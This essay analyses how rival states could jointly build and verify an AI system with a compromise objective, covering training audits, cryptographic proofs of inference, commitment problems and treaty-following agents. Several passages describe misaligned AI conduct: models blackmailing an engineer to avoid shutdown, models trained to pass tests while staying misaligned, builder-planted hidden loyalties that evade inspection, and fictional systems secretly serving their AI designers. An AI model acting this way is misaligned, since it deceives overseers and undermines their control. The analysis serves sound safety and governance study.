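In a response to *AI 2027*, a forum contributor named Gatlen doubted that two rival AI systems would build a successor together. If one is much more capable, the weaker one cannot tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it during the design. The weaker system will demand better terms to cover that risk, possibly better than the stronger one will accept. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling.

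The same thing could happen to A and B. Under the Nash split, B gets 0.42 from the joint system, compared with 0.32 from racing. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A has rigged the system to leave B with nothing. B would then need to be promised a share of at least 0.53 to expect as much as it would from racing. If A were honest, it would refuse, because the remaining 0.47 is less than the 0.48 it expects from racing. But if A had rigged the system, it would agree, since it would not intend to give B that share.

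Gatlen's other main objection is that an AI system's values may be too entangled with the rest of the system to transfer to a successor, a problem that Dai also considered. Gatlen gives about a 90% chance that the transfer would take Agent-5, the American system in *AI 2027*, more than a year, but says this estimate is intuition. The objection matters less for states because they can write their goals down.

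As an alternative, Gatlen suggests a lottery. Suppose a fight between the two systems would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving its Chinese rival in control. They could instead agree to a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80% chance of deleting the rival. Each would double its chance of ending up in control, and nobody would have to combine two sets of values. But somebody would have to make sure that the loser was deleted, and Gatlen points out that no stronger third party exists to do it.

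The gradual replacement described in the note to *AI 2027* discourages a side from pulling out halfway but does not address deceit in the design. B would do better to insist on a system simple enough for its own engineers to check, even if A could build a more capable one alone. In the original example, the race is worth 0.80 to the two states together, and a safe joint system is worth 1. They could give up almost a fifth of the system's value for simplicity and still gain from the deal.

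### Five things to check

B has to check more than the finished model, because A could interfere at any stage.

| What B checks | What A could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples that teach the system to favour A |
| Code | Replace the agreed scoring formula with a slightly different one |
| Training run | Depart from the agreed data or code partway through |
| Final parameters | Change them after training ends |
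| Running copy | Run a different model from the one B inspected |

B's engineers can read the code, and both states can approve the data before training starts. To detect any later swap of files, the states can use a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. It is practically impossible to produce a different file with the same fingerprint. The engineers record the hashes of the data and the code, save the parameters at regular intervals during training, and record the hash of each saved version.

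B can then check any stretch of training by loading one saved version on its own computers, repeating the agreed steps and comparing the result with the next saved version. Spot checks take little computing but may miss a small change. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and A tampered with 10 of them. If B repeats 100 stretches chosen at random, it has about a 65% chance of catching A. If A tampered with only one, B's chance is 10%. For a system this important, B should repeat the whole run, which takes about as much computing as the original.

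The copies may still differ slightly, because chips vary in how they round numbers. B has to decide how large a difference to accept, and A could try to hide a change within that margin. If both states use identical chips and software that always performs the calculations in the same order, the margin can be very small.

A could also exploit the random choices in training. The parameters usually start at random values, and training usually takes the data in random order. If A controlled these choices, it could train many versions in secret and propose the settings that happened to favour it. To prevent this, each state can choose a secret number and record its hash before either number becomes public. The states then combine the two numbers to settle every random choice.

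The last item, the running copy, was the hardest to check until recently. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

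If the states demanded a proof for only one answer in 1,000, picked at random afterwards, the overhead would fall to between 7% and 10%. After checking 1,000 answers, B would almost certainly have detected a substitute model that gave one answer in 100. But B would probably miss a substitute that A used only once, for a decision about a war. So the states should require a proof for every major decision and sample the rest.

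### The agreed training may not produce the agreed goal

If every check in the table passes, B knows that the agreed training took place and that the resulting model is the one running, but B still doesn't know what the model will pursue.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that correct training data can be a poor guide to how the trained model will behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and always resisted them, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With a new set of examples, in which the assistant also tended to reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

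The assistant did the right thing in every example in both sets. An inspector who approved the data for that reason could not have predicted that one model would misbehave five times as often as the other.

Good test results can mislead inspectors too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases like those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but did not improve the results of separate automated audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

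Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice carried over better. This training set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like cases, but it reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much and gave the best overall result on a broader assessment. A and B might therefore do well to teach their system the reasons for the bargain, such as why each state's interests have the weight they do, as well as showing it correct splits. But these experiments concerned general ethical conduct, and a model could learn the idea of fairness to both states and still miss an agreed split of 58% and 42% by a wide margin.

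By December, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) sounded less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That would hurt a joint system most in situations that neither state considered when they agreed to the bargain, since those are the least like the training data.

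### How well can anyone confirm a model's goals?

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

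The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. A closer review might have raised or lowered confidence.

The most worrying part for rivals is that the favourable verdict depended on the system's limitations. A joint system worth a treaty between great powers would be very capable, so the states could not rely on such limitations to keep them safe.

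In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are talking about verifying and auditing safety claims before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. A and B would need an even more precise measurement, because a system that fully accepts human control could still favour A.

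Inspectors could also look inside the model. Lindsey expects that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor the network's internal activity, which could reveal that a model was deceiving its inspectors.

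Such a monitor would be valuable to B even if it couldn't recover the whole objective, which is still a long way off. Lindsey's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but has shifted toward problems it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

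### A loyalty planted by one builder

Most of this research is about detecting goals that developers gave a model by accident. B has more to fear from a *hidden loyalty*, a preference for A that A's engineers put there on purpose. Developers want to fix accidental errors, but A's engineers would design a hidden loyalty to survive the inspections they expect from B. The system could treat both states fairly for years and favour A only once, in a decision large enough to settle the rivalry. B could not detect such a loyalty by averaging the system's behaviour over thousands of ordinary decisions.

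Companies have had little reason to study deliberately engineered misalignment in their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, covers it in less than a page. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, a builder can plant behaviour that no practical test of the finished model would reveal.

Suppose an honest deal gives A 0.58, while a system secretly loyal to A would give it the whole 1 if the loyalty went undetected. If B discovered the loyalty, the deal would collapse and A would be back to the 0.48 it expects from racing. A state that cared only about these numbers would cheat unless inspections gave B at least an 81% chance of catching it. Penalties lower this threshold. If A would also lose allies and trade when caught, leaving it with 0.28, a 58% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

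Weaker inspections can still help if B thinks A may well be honest. In the earlier case, B puts the chance of a rigged system at 40%, too high for any split to satisfy both. If an inspection that would catch 55% of hidden loyalties finds nothing, B should lower its estimate to about 23%. A share of 0.42 is then worth slightly more to B than racing.

An imperfect inspection could therefore save the deal, but only if B knows roughly how reliable it is. The two states could estimate this through exercises in which A's engineers plant loyalties in small test models and B's inspectors try to find them, after which the teams swap roles. The results would probably overstate the inspectors' reliability, because A has no reason to use its best tricks in an exercise.

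The builders may also include AI systems with their own aims. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 is secretly loyal to the two AI systems that designed it, and both governments lose. A and B therefore share an interest in checking any AI tools they use to design the system, and neither should rely on a tool that only the other understands.

### Who inspects, and when

Joint construction is most useful for confirming that the agreed training took place. If both states approve the data, read the code and repeat the run, A has very few ways to hide a change. The weakest point is the data, because a large model trains on far more text than people can read. Each state would have to screen it with its own AI systems, and a few harmful examples might get through. The states could reduce this risk by training on a smaller set that both have examined closely, but the resulting system would be somewhat less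 capable.

To learn what goal the system pursues, each state should write tests that the other never sees. Kutasov and colleagues' results show why. If A's engineers knew B's tests, they could train the system to pass them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. B should also have full access to the system's parameters and internal activity, since its written output may not reveal its intentions.

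Outside evaluators have already worked inside rival companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would help to assess how companies train their models as well as the finished products, which is close to what a joint project would need.

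Deeper access can produce findings that a developer might not welcome. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review covered how much AI was speeding up AI research, which is easier to measure than an AI's goals.

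*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that these arrangements are much too weak because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take back, whereas bank supervisors get their authority from the law. METR acknowledges the social ties. The objection would be even stronger between states. If A could dismiss the inspectors, they would give B little assurance, however skilled they were, so B needs its own people on site with rights that the agreement guarantees.

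Inspections are also more useful before the transfer of resources than after it. While B still has its own programme, it can refuse a suspicious-looking system and return to the race, where it expects 0.32. Once B has closed that programme, A knows that B may be left with nothing if it refuses.

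## Keeping the bargain once the system runs

Suppose the joint system passes every inspection, and B hands over its chips and closes its own programme. A, which hosts the system, could redirect it the next day. This is a *commitment problem*. Both states prefer the deal to a race, but A will later have a reason to break the deal, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Fearon thought that an indivisible prize could cause a war even if both sides were sure to keep their promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, disagreed. War is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would always prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. They fight only because the loser of the peaceful lottery might not accept the result. Powell compares this lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if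 the loser can still go to court.

If A and B drew lots for the system, the loser would have to honor the agreement once, just after losing everything. A shared goal avoids that loss, but A has to honor the agreement for as long as the system runs, even though it gets 0.58 and could try to take 1.

### How much risk each side would take

B has to weigh its share against the chance that A will redirect the system and leave B with nothing. If B's share is 0.42, the highest chance it can accept is 1 − 0.32/0.42, or about 24%. If B values a share *s* at √*s*, the limit rises to about 51%.

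Diminishing returns also make A less tempted to seize the system. If a failed attempt would send both states back to the race, A gains by trying when its chance of success is above 19% if its utility is proportional to its share, or above 54% with square-root utility. The calculation is the same as for a hidden loyalty.

A long-running system gives A many opportunities to seize it. If B's benefits arrive evenly over thirty years, B can accept a seizure risk of slightly under 2% a year, or a little over 5% with square-root utility. At 2% a year, A would have a better than 40% chance of seizing the system during the thirty years, but B could accept this because it would keep what it had already received. A could also have half a dozen governments in that time, and B would be relying on all of them.

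### When the deal makes one side stronger

Powell's more general result explains why handing over the chips is dangerous. A state that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise to accept less than it will soon be able to take. Bargaining therefore breaks down if power shifts by more than the *bargaining surplus* from one period to the next. This surplus is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

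In the original example, the surplus is 0.20. Suppose that B's chips and engineers would raise A's chance of winning a later, disaster-free race from 0.6 to 0.95. A could then expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from racing and would accept no less from the deal, leaving B at most 0.24. B would do better to race now, when it can expect 0.32. The deal can survive only if A's chance of winning a later race stays at or below 0.85, where A could expect 0.68 and B would still get 0.32.

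This calculation assumes that A would have to race again to get more. If A could retrain the system without losing anything, B couldn't count on the bargain.

A could make up the difference by giving B at least 0.08 before the transfer, in a form A couldn't take back, such as finished power stations in B's territory. A must do this in advance because, in Powell's model, the state that is growing stronger can give away everything it has today but can't commit to being generous later. A would still end up with as much as 0.68. Alternatively, B could keep enough of its own programme to hold A's chance of winning a later race below 0.85, although some of the race would then continue.

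### Influence without seizure

A can pull the system toward its own side without seizing it. Critch and Russell left such continuing influence out of their model, but economists have studied it in companies and governments under the name *common agency*. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) analysed the case where several principals separately offer one agent payments that depend on results. For example, a broker may sell for competing manufacturers, or state and federal governments may both tax the same firm.

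They found that the principals never overpay for what the agent does. Each principal can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with its own, so if there were a cheaper way to get the same behaviour, one of them would use it. But the agent may not take the best action. The principals can be sure of getting that action only if, working together, they could get it for no more than they would pay if they could watch the agent. If they would have to pay more, acting separately usually makes the result even worse. This gives A and B another reason to watch what the system does and not only what it achieves.

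Another paper from the same year, Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, considers principals who have complete information and offer a payment for every action the agent might take. In one natural kind of equilibrium, each principal's payments rise and fall by exactly as much as its own benefit does, and the agent always takes an efficient action. Other equilibria may be inefficient. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) extends the efficiency result to principals for whom an extra dollar matters less as they get richer.

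An efficient result can still be expensive for the states. In the two-issue example, B would pay the agent up to 2 for issue 1, so A has to pay 2 to win it, and B likewise pays 2 for issue 2. Each state wins its main issue, which it values at 8, but gains only 6 after paying. When the states compete over a fixed capacity, each would pay up to the full value of every extra bit, so the agent collects everything and neither state gains. Dixit and colleagues found the same pattern among lobbies competing for government transfers, and suggested that the lobbies would all agree to a "constitution" banning such lobbying if they could commit to one beforehand.

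A compromise objective could serve as that constitution. A system with no goals of its own has no use for payments, so the states would have no reason to outbid each other. But A could still influence the system by threatening to harm B, whose interests the system also serves. Suppose the system maximizes an equal-weight sum, and A announces that it will cut off trade worth 0.15 to B unless the system moves 0.10 of the capacity from B to A. Moving the capacity leaves the sum unchanged, but B would lose 0.15 if the system refused, so the system moves it. The builders would have to choose a policy that ignores such threats, or the treaty would have to count them as a breach.

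Bernheim and Whinston also found that their theory barely restricts how the principals divide the gains. Each principal can count only on what it would get if the agent did nothing. If A and B launched the system and left the terms to be settled by their later attempts to influence it, B could be sure of little more than its fallback.

### Who can correct the system?

The simplest way to protect B is to make the system impossible to change, but then nobody could fix any mistake in the objective.

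| Who can change the system | Danger of seizure | What happens to mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A can take everything | A fixes those that hurt A |
| Either state | Whoever acts first can take everything | Either state can fix them quickly |
| Both together | Neither can take it by retraining | The states fix those that hurt both |
| Nobody | Neither can take it by retraining | They are permanent |

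Suppose nobody can change the system, and there is a probability *e* that a mistake in its objective makes it worthless to both states. B would sign if *e* is below 24%, the same limit as for seizure. A has more to lose by giving up the race and would sign only if *e* is below 1 − 0.48/0.58, or about 17%. A, the stronger state, therefore has more reason to want a way to correct the system, but B least wants to trust A with one.

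Each state could have its own off switch, because a state that can only stop the system can't redirect it toward that state's goals. Any change to the system's objective would need both states' consent.

But an off switch also gives its owner bargaining power. If stopping the system returned both states to the original race, their fallbacks would still be 0.48 and 0.32, and new talks would lead to the same split. But if B has closed its programme, and A would therefore win a renewed race with probability 0.9 if no disaster occurred, the fallbacks become 0.72 and 0.08, and the Nash split leaves B with 0.18. A's threat to stop the system would be credible, because racing would be worth more to A than its current 0.58.

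The treaty could limit this by allowing each state only short pauses, after which the system restarts on its old terms unless both agree otherwise. A few days might be enough to investigate a suspected dangerous malfunction. If it turned out to be real, both states would probably want to extend the pause.

### Deadlock over changes

Requiring joint consent works well for mistakes that hurt both states. If the system misreads a weather model and floods farmland on both sides of the border, neither government will defend the error.

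A mistake that favours one side is much harder to fix. Suppose the system drifts until A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.34. A can veto the correction, and B can't credibly threaten to leave, because 0.34 is still more than it expects from racing. Under joint consent, an error of up to 0.10 in either direction could last indefinitely.

The states could avoid this by agreeing on a result instead of a particular version of the system. For example, the treaty could require engineers to restore the 58–42 split whenever an agreed test shows that the system has moved more than 0.02 away from it, and neither side could veto the correction. An independent panel could run the test. Powell's point about arbitration applies here too, since A could ignore the panel if it controlled the building. But B would then know that A had broken the deal, whereas under joint consent A could block the correction without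 breaking any rule.

The states also need a rule for what happens while they disagree. Whichever state the error favours will stall if the system keeps running as it is, and the state with the better fallback will stall if the system stops. Going back to the last version that both approved is usually fairer, although that version may not be able to handle whatever made the change necessary.

### Expiry dates and renegotiation

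An expiry date would limit how long any mistake could last. It would also let the two governments take account of things they hadn't foreseen, such as a new technology or a change in what their citizens want.

However, the states would renegotiate from their positions at the time. Suppose the system runs for two terms of equal value, and that by the end of the first, A would win a renewed, disaster-free race with probability 0.9. B would get 0.42 in the first term but only 0.18 in the second, an average of 0.30, so it would do better to race at the outset. To make the deal worthwhile for B, A would have to offer it at least 0.46 in the first term. A could accept this because it would still average 0.68 over the two terms.

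As the date for renegotiation approached, both states would also have a reason to arm, just as they did before the first bargain. Any bets between them would make them disagree about when to renegotiate. If settling those bets had moved most of the weight to A, B would want to renegotiate as early as possible and A would want to wait.

The states also have to decide what happens if the new talks fail. If the system shuts down, the race resumes, possibly with more dangerous technology than before. If it continues on the old terms, the state that prefers those terms has no reason to negotiate, and the expiry date has little effect. A narrower review would avoid most of these problems. The states could meet every five years to correct mistakes and add new subjects, while the treaty kept the shares at 58 and 42. They would give up the chance to adjust the shares as circumstances change, but neither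 would gain by arming before a review.

### An AI enforcer

AI might also supply the higher authority that rival states lack. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that states willing to compromise could design AI systems that embody the compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They call this speculative, but think it could solve commitment problems.

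Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They also assume that developers learn how to give such a system the intended goal, which they think is possible with enough time and effort. An AI enforcer wouldn't grow old, and it could keep copies of itself in many places. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damage to stored data, could preserve its goal almost perfectly.

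The enforcer might still come to interpret its goal differently as it learns. For unfamiliar or high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original system, briefing them differently and having them discuss what to do. A majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds could cancel out random drift.

A and B could use fresh copies even without an enforcer. If B suspected that the joint system had begun to favour A, the states could start the version they both approved, give it the disputed decision and compare its answer with the joint system's. This could expose drift since approval, but not a mistake present from the start.

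Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could last for millions of years. They are confident that it could preserve information and resist outside threats. They are less certain that developers could align the AI systems and keep the systems' values stable, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

If A couldn't overrule the enforcer, B would have very little to fear from A. But if the enforcer had the wrong goal, the two states might be unable to overrule it even together. In the fictional case of Consensus-1, such an enforcer serves the AI systems that designed it, and no government can stop it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that locking in bad values could be catastrophic. They think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as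 democratic votes or moral reflection. For A and B, the obvious exception would be a joint decision by their governments. The governments could still deadlock, but A couldn't change the system alone.

The states could build the arrangement to last a few decades rather than make it permanent at once, then extend it as they became more confident about the technology and about what they wanted. Starting small makes mistakes easier to fix, but it leaves B least protected at the beginning, when A could still defeat the enforcer.

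### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a more modest way to make promises credible. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would follow its instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. The proposal adapts the idea of law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* as "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

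Before acting, an agent would look for parts of the treaty that its plan might violate and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the plan would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was above an agreed limit.

Treaty-following agents would not have a compromise objective, since A's agents would still work for A, but they could help protect a joint system that has one. The treaty could forbid changing the system's parameters without both governments' signatures. If AI agents did most of the work in A's data centres, A would need their help to redirect the system, and they would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss a similar problem, in which a state that is behind in AI may doubt that the leader will keep sharing the benefits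 once it is far ahead. They think treaty-following agents could make the leader's promise to share nearly irrevocable.

Without such a safeguard, AI could make treaties easier to break. Today, a government that wants to cheat needs the help of officials, who may refuse, talk to the press or worry about prosecution. An AI agent that is loyal only to its government has much less reason to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

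They also discuss many ways the proposal could fail. An agent might obey the treaty only when it thinks someone is testing it, and they concede that preventing this will take further research. Its written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method, but further questioning showed that they had relied on a general literature search, including reports by non-profit groups. B therefore couldn't rely on the explanations from A's agents alone to confirm that they were following the treaty.

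A state could also try to corrupt the evidence. International law allows anyone interpreting a treaty to consider how its parties have applied it, so A could flood the internet with false accounts of what both sides had accepted. A network of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably in part to influence language models. Tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that agents could accept only authenticated records of how the parties applied the treaty.

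Honest agents might still disagree about what a treaty means. Government lawyers often choose whichever defensible reading suits their own side, and A may want its agents to do the same. The states could reduce such disputes by writing their own rules of interpretation and appointing a tribunal. They could also write far more detailed treaties than usual, because AI agents can read very long texts quickly. A ban on changing certain files would cause far fewer disputes than a promise to treat B's projects fairly.

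B would also need to know which agents A was using. A could publish its agents' instructions and then run agents with different instructions, or give the forbidden task to a department the treaty didn't cover. A treaty covering every AI agent in A's territory would close the second loophole but would be much harder to verify. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer might help with both problems, if B could see all the relevant computers.

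The most serious weakness is that A would still control its agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to be able to halt them at any moment, so A could switch them off and have people or ordinary software retrain the joint system. They also leave open when a state may withdraw from the treaty. If A could leave at a month's notice, its agents would be free to help with the seizure a month later. On the other hand, the states could amend the treaty whenever both agreed, so they could correct a mistake in it.

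Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too unreliable for the proposal, but future agents wouldn't have to be perfect. If B puts the chance of a seizure at 40%, the agents would need to prevent only about two attempts in five to bring that chance below 24%. They could also make an attempt slower and harder to hide, which helps B only if B still has time to respond. The notice period for withdrawal should therefore be at least as long as B would need to rebuild its own programme.

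## A shared objective compared with shared control and separate systems

Even when AI agents obey a treaty, each still works for one state. A and B could go further and keep entirely separate systems, splitting the chips and energy between the two states instead of giving one system a compromise objective. They could also build a joint system that acts only when both governments consent, or draw lots to decide which state owns a system outright.

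### The four designs in numbers

The running example can cover all four designs with a few more assumptions. As before, the value of a share equals its size, and the states divide the gains by the Nash solution. A compromise objective and a lottery waste nothing, so each has a total of 1. Shared control loses a tenth of the total to waiting for the two governments to agree. Separate systems also lose a tenth, because they duplicate each other's work and interfere with each other.

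The results also depend on what happens if A cheats:

- With a compromise objective, A retrains the system and B gets nothing.
- With joint consent, A walks out and the system stops. B has closed its programme, so A wins the renewed race with probability 0.9 if there is no disaster.
- With separate systems, A secretly builds more than its share. B finds out and the race resumes, but A's chance of winning a disaster-free race is now 0.7 instead of 0.6.
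- With a lottery, A accepts the result if it wins and returns to the original race if it loses.

| Design | Total | A and B get | A and B get if A cheats | Highest chance of cheating B would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise objective | 1.00 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 1 and 0 | 24% |
| Joint consent | 0.90 | 0.53 and 0.37 | 0.72 and 0.08 | 17% |
| Separate systems | 0.90 | 0.53 and 0.37 | 0.56 and 0.24 | 38% |
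| Lottery | 1.00 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 35% |

The loss of a tenth is a guess, but any design that loses less than 0.20 can still be better than the race. A has the least incentive to cheat with separate systems. Cheating would raise its utility by only 0.03, so a small penalty would deter it. The incentive is strongest under a compromise objective, because A would get everything if it cheated successfully.

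Joint consent does badly here only because B has closed its programme. Keeping that programme ready can matter more to B than which design it signs. If B had done so and the race could resume on the original terms, A would lose by walking out, getting 0.48 instead of 0.53. If A did so anyway, B would still get its 0.32, so B could sign without trusting A.

The lottery's 35% is misleading, because A would go back to racing after a loss if it could. To prevent this, both states would have to give up the means to race before the draw, and a third party would then have to hold the chips.

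### Checking, mistakes and revision

Separate systems are probably the easiest to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure how much power a data centre uses, though they might miss a hidden site. Under joint consent, inspectors would have to confirm that the system can't act without both keys and that it doesn't mislead the officers who hold them. A lottery needs a fair draw, which the states can run with secret numbers and hashes, and then proof that the loser has disarmed. A compromise objective is the hardest to check, because nobody can yet reliably confirm what goal a powerful model pursues.

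The best design for handling a mistaken goal depends on how far the damage spreads. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a mistake that makes it worthless, and mistakes in separate systems are independent.

| | Both states lose everything | Exactly one state loses everything |
|---|---|---|
| One joint system | 10% | 0% |
| Separate systems, damage stays at home | 1% | 18% |
| Separate systems, damage spreads to both | 19% | 0% |

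Two separate systems provide some insurance against a mistake that only wastes a state's own resources, but they nearly double the danger if a faulty system could escape and take over the world. The difference between having one system and two shrinks if both states use the same flawed training method, since their systems would then tend to fail together. Separate systems also rule out the possibility that an error in a shared objective moves capacity from B to A without either state noticing.

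Under joint consent, the officers can catch mistakes they recognise before they turn their keys. Revision is also easy in one respect, because the states can decide each new question differently. With separate systems, each state can correct its own system without asking, and only a change to the division of resources needs a new agreement. Under a lottery, only the winner can change anything. A compromise objective is the hardest to revise safely, because a state with the power to correct the system's objective could also use that power to seize the system.

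### Separate agents still have to cooperate

With separate systems, each principal's outcome also depends on what the other's system does. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when each principal hands all its decisions to its own agent. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one took the beach road instead, they would average 4. The cars can miss this higher average even if each car's objective exactly matches its passenger's.

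Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from opposite (0) to identical (1) |
| Individual capability | How much of the utility within its reach an agent obtains, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match one another |
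| Collective capability | How much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieve |

Two cars have a collective capability of 0 if they always sit in the same traffic jam and 1 if they always take different roads. Any of the four measures can be high while the others are low, so a perfectly loyal agent may still cooperate badly.

The main theorem limits the principals' *welfare regret*, which is how far their average utility falls short of the best possible average:

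regret ≤ (4K/n) · Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term covers misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of principal *i*'s agent, mᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K depends on how one measures the distance between two utility functions. The part in square brackets covers the agents' own failures. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the worst equilibrium, perfectly rational agents average w₀, and agents that make mistakes average w_ε. The best possible average is w*, and CC is collective capability. The number r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

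The remainder, R, can appear when agents scale their principals' utilities by different amounts. In the two-issue example, multiplying A's utilities by 10 won it both issues. If A's agent did this and the two agents then maximized the sum of their own utilities, that agent's individual alignment would still be a perfect 1, but the states would average 5 instead of 8. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment, capability and cooperation guarantee only a Pareto-optimal result for the principals. Separate systems therefore still need a bargain over weights, but the agents have to make it.

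To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games, mostly with about ten outcomes, and varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. Larger games showed the same pattern, but the theorem's limit was further from the actual results. They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, which requires seeing the agents act both alone and together.

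Random games are weak evidence of how often two states' systems would clash. The theory also measures results by average utility, which doesn't capture whether each state does better than it would by racing. Because the theory assumes one agent for each principal, it can't show whether a joint system would do better than separate ones. A joint system has no second agent to clash with, but both states suffer if it is misaligned.

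### Rules for agents with different masters

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that serve different principals but work on the same thing. Each agent first announces what it intends to do and which files or other resources it will touch. A program called the coordinator compares the announcements and reports any overlap. The agents then negotiate, and if they can't agree, they pass the dispute to an arbiter. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed resources. In the strictest mode, agents can't act until the coordinator authorizes them.

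In one demonstration, a Claude agent planned a security fix while another planned to tidy some of the same files. Each concluded separately that the fix should go first, and the second agent then redid its work on the corrected files. In another demonstration, agents for a father, a mother and a child planned a holiday. The father's agent preferred two days of camping, and the mother's preferred a small hotel on one of them, so they settled on one night of each.

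Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing a piece of software. The review took 27 seconds with the protocol and 132 seconds when the agents took turns with a human in between. The time lost to waiting and rework fell from 69 seconds to 3. This was a single run, and much of the improvement came from letting the agents work at the same time, which other methods could also allow.

The protocol assumes an honest coordinator, so rivals would have to agree on who runs it. The coordinator compares only what the agents declare. If A's agent announced a dam on A's own land but didn't mention the river, the coordinator would find no conflict with B's farms downstream. A freeze also favors whichever state prefers things as they are. The protocol would be most useful to states that have already agreed who owns what and want to avoid accidents.

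### Two keys and two owners

Shared control has a longer history than shared objectives. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles under a dual-key arrangement, in which a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed that any launch would be a joint decision. The arrangement lasted until the missiles became obsolete, and neither side tried to fire one alone.

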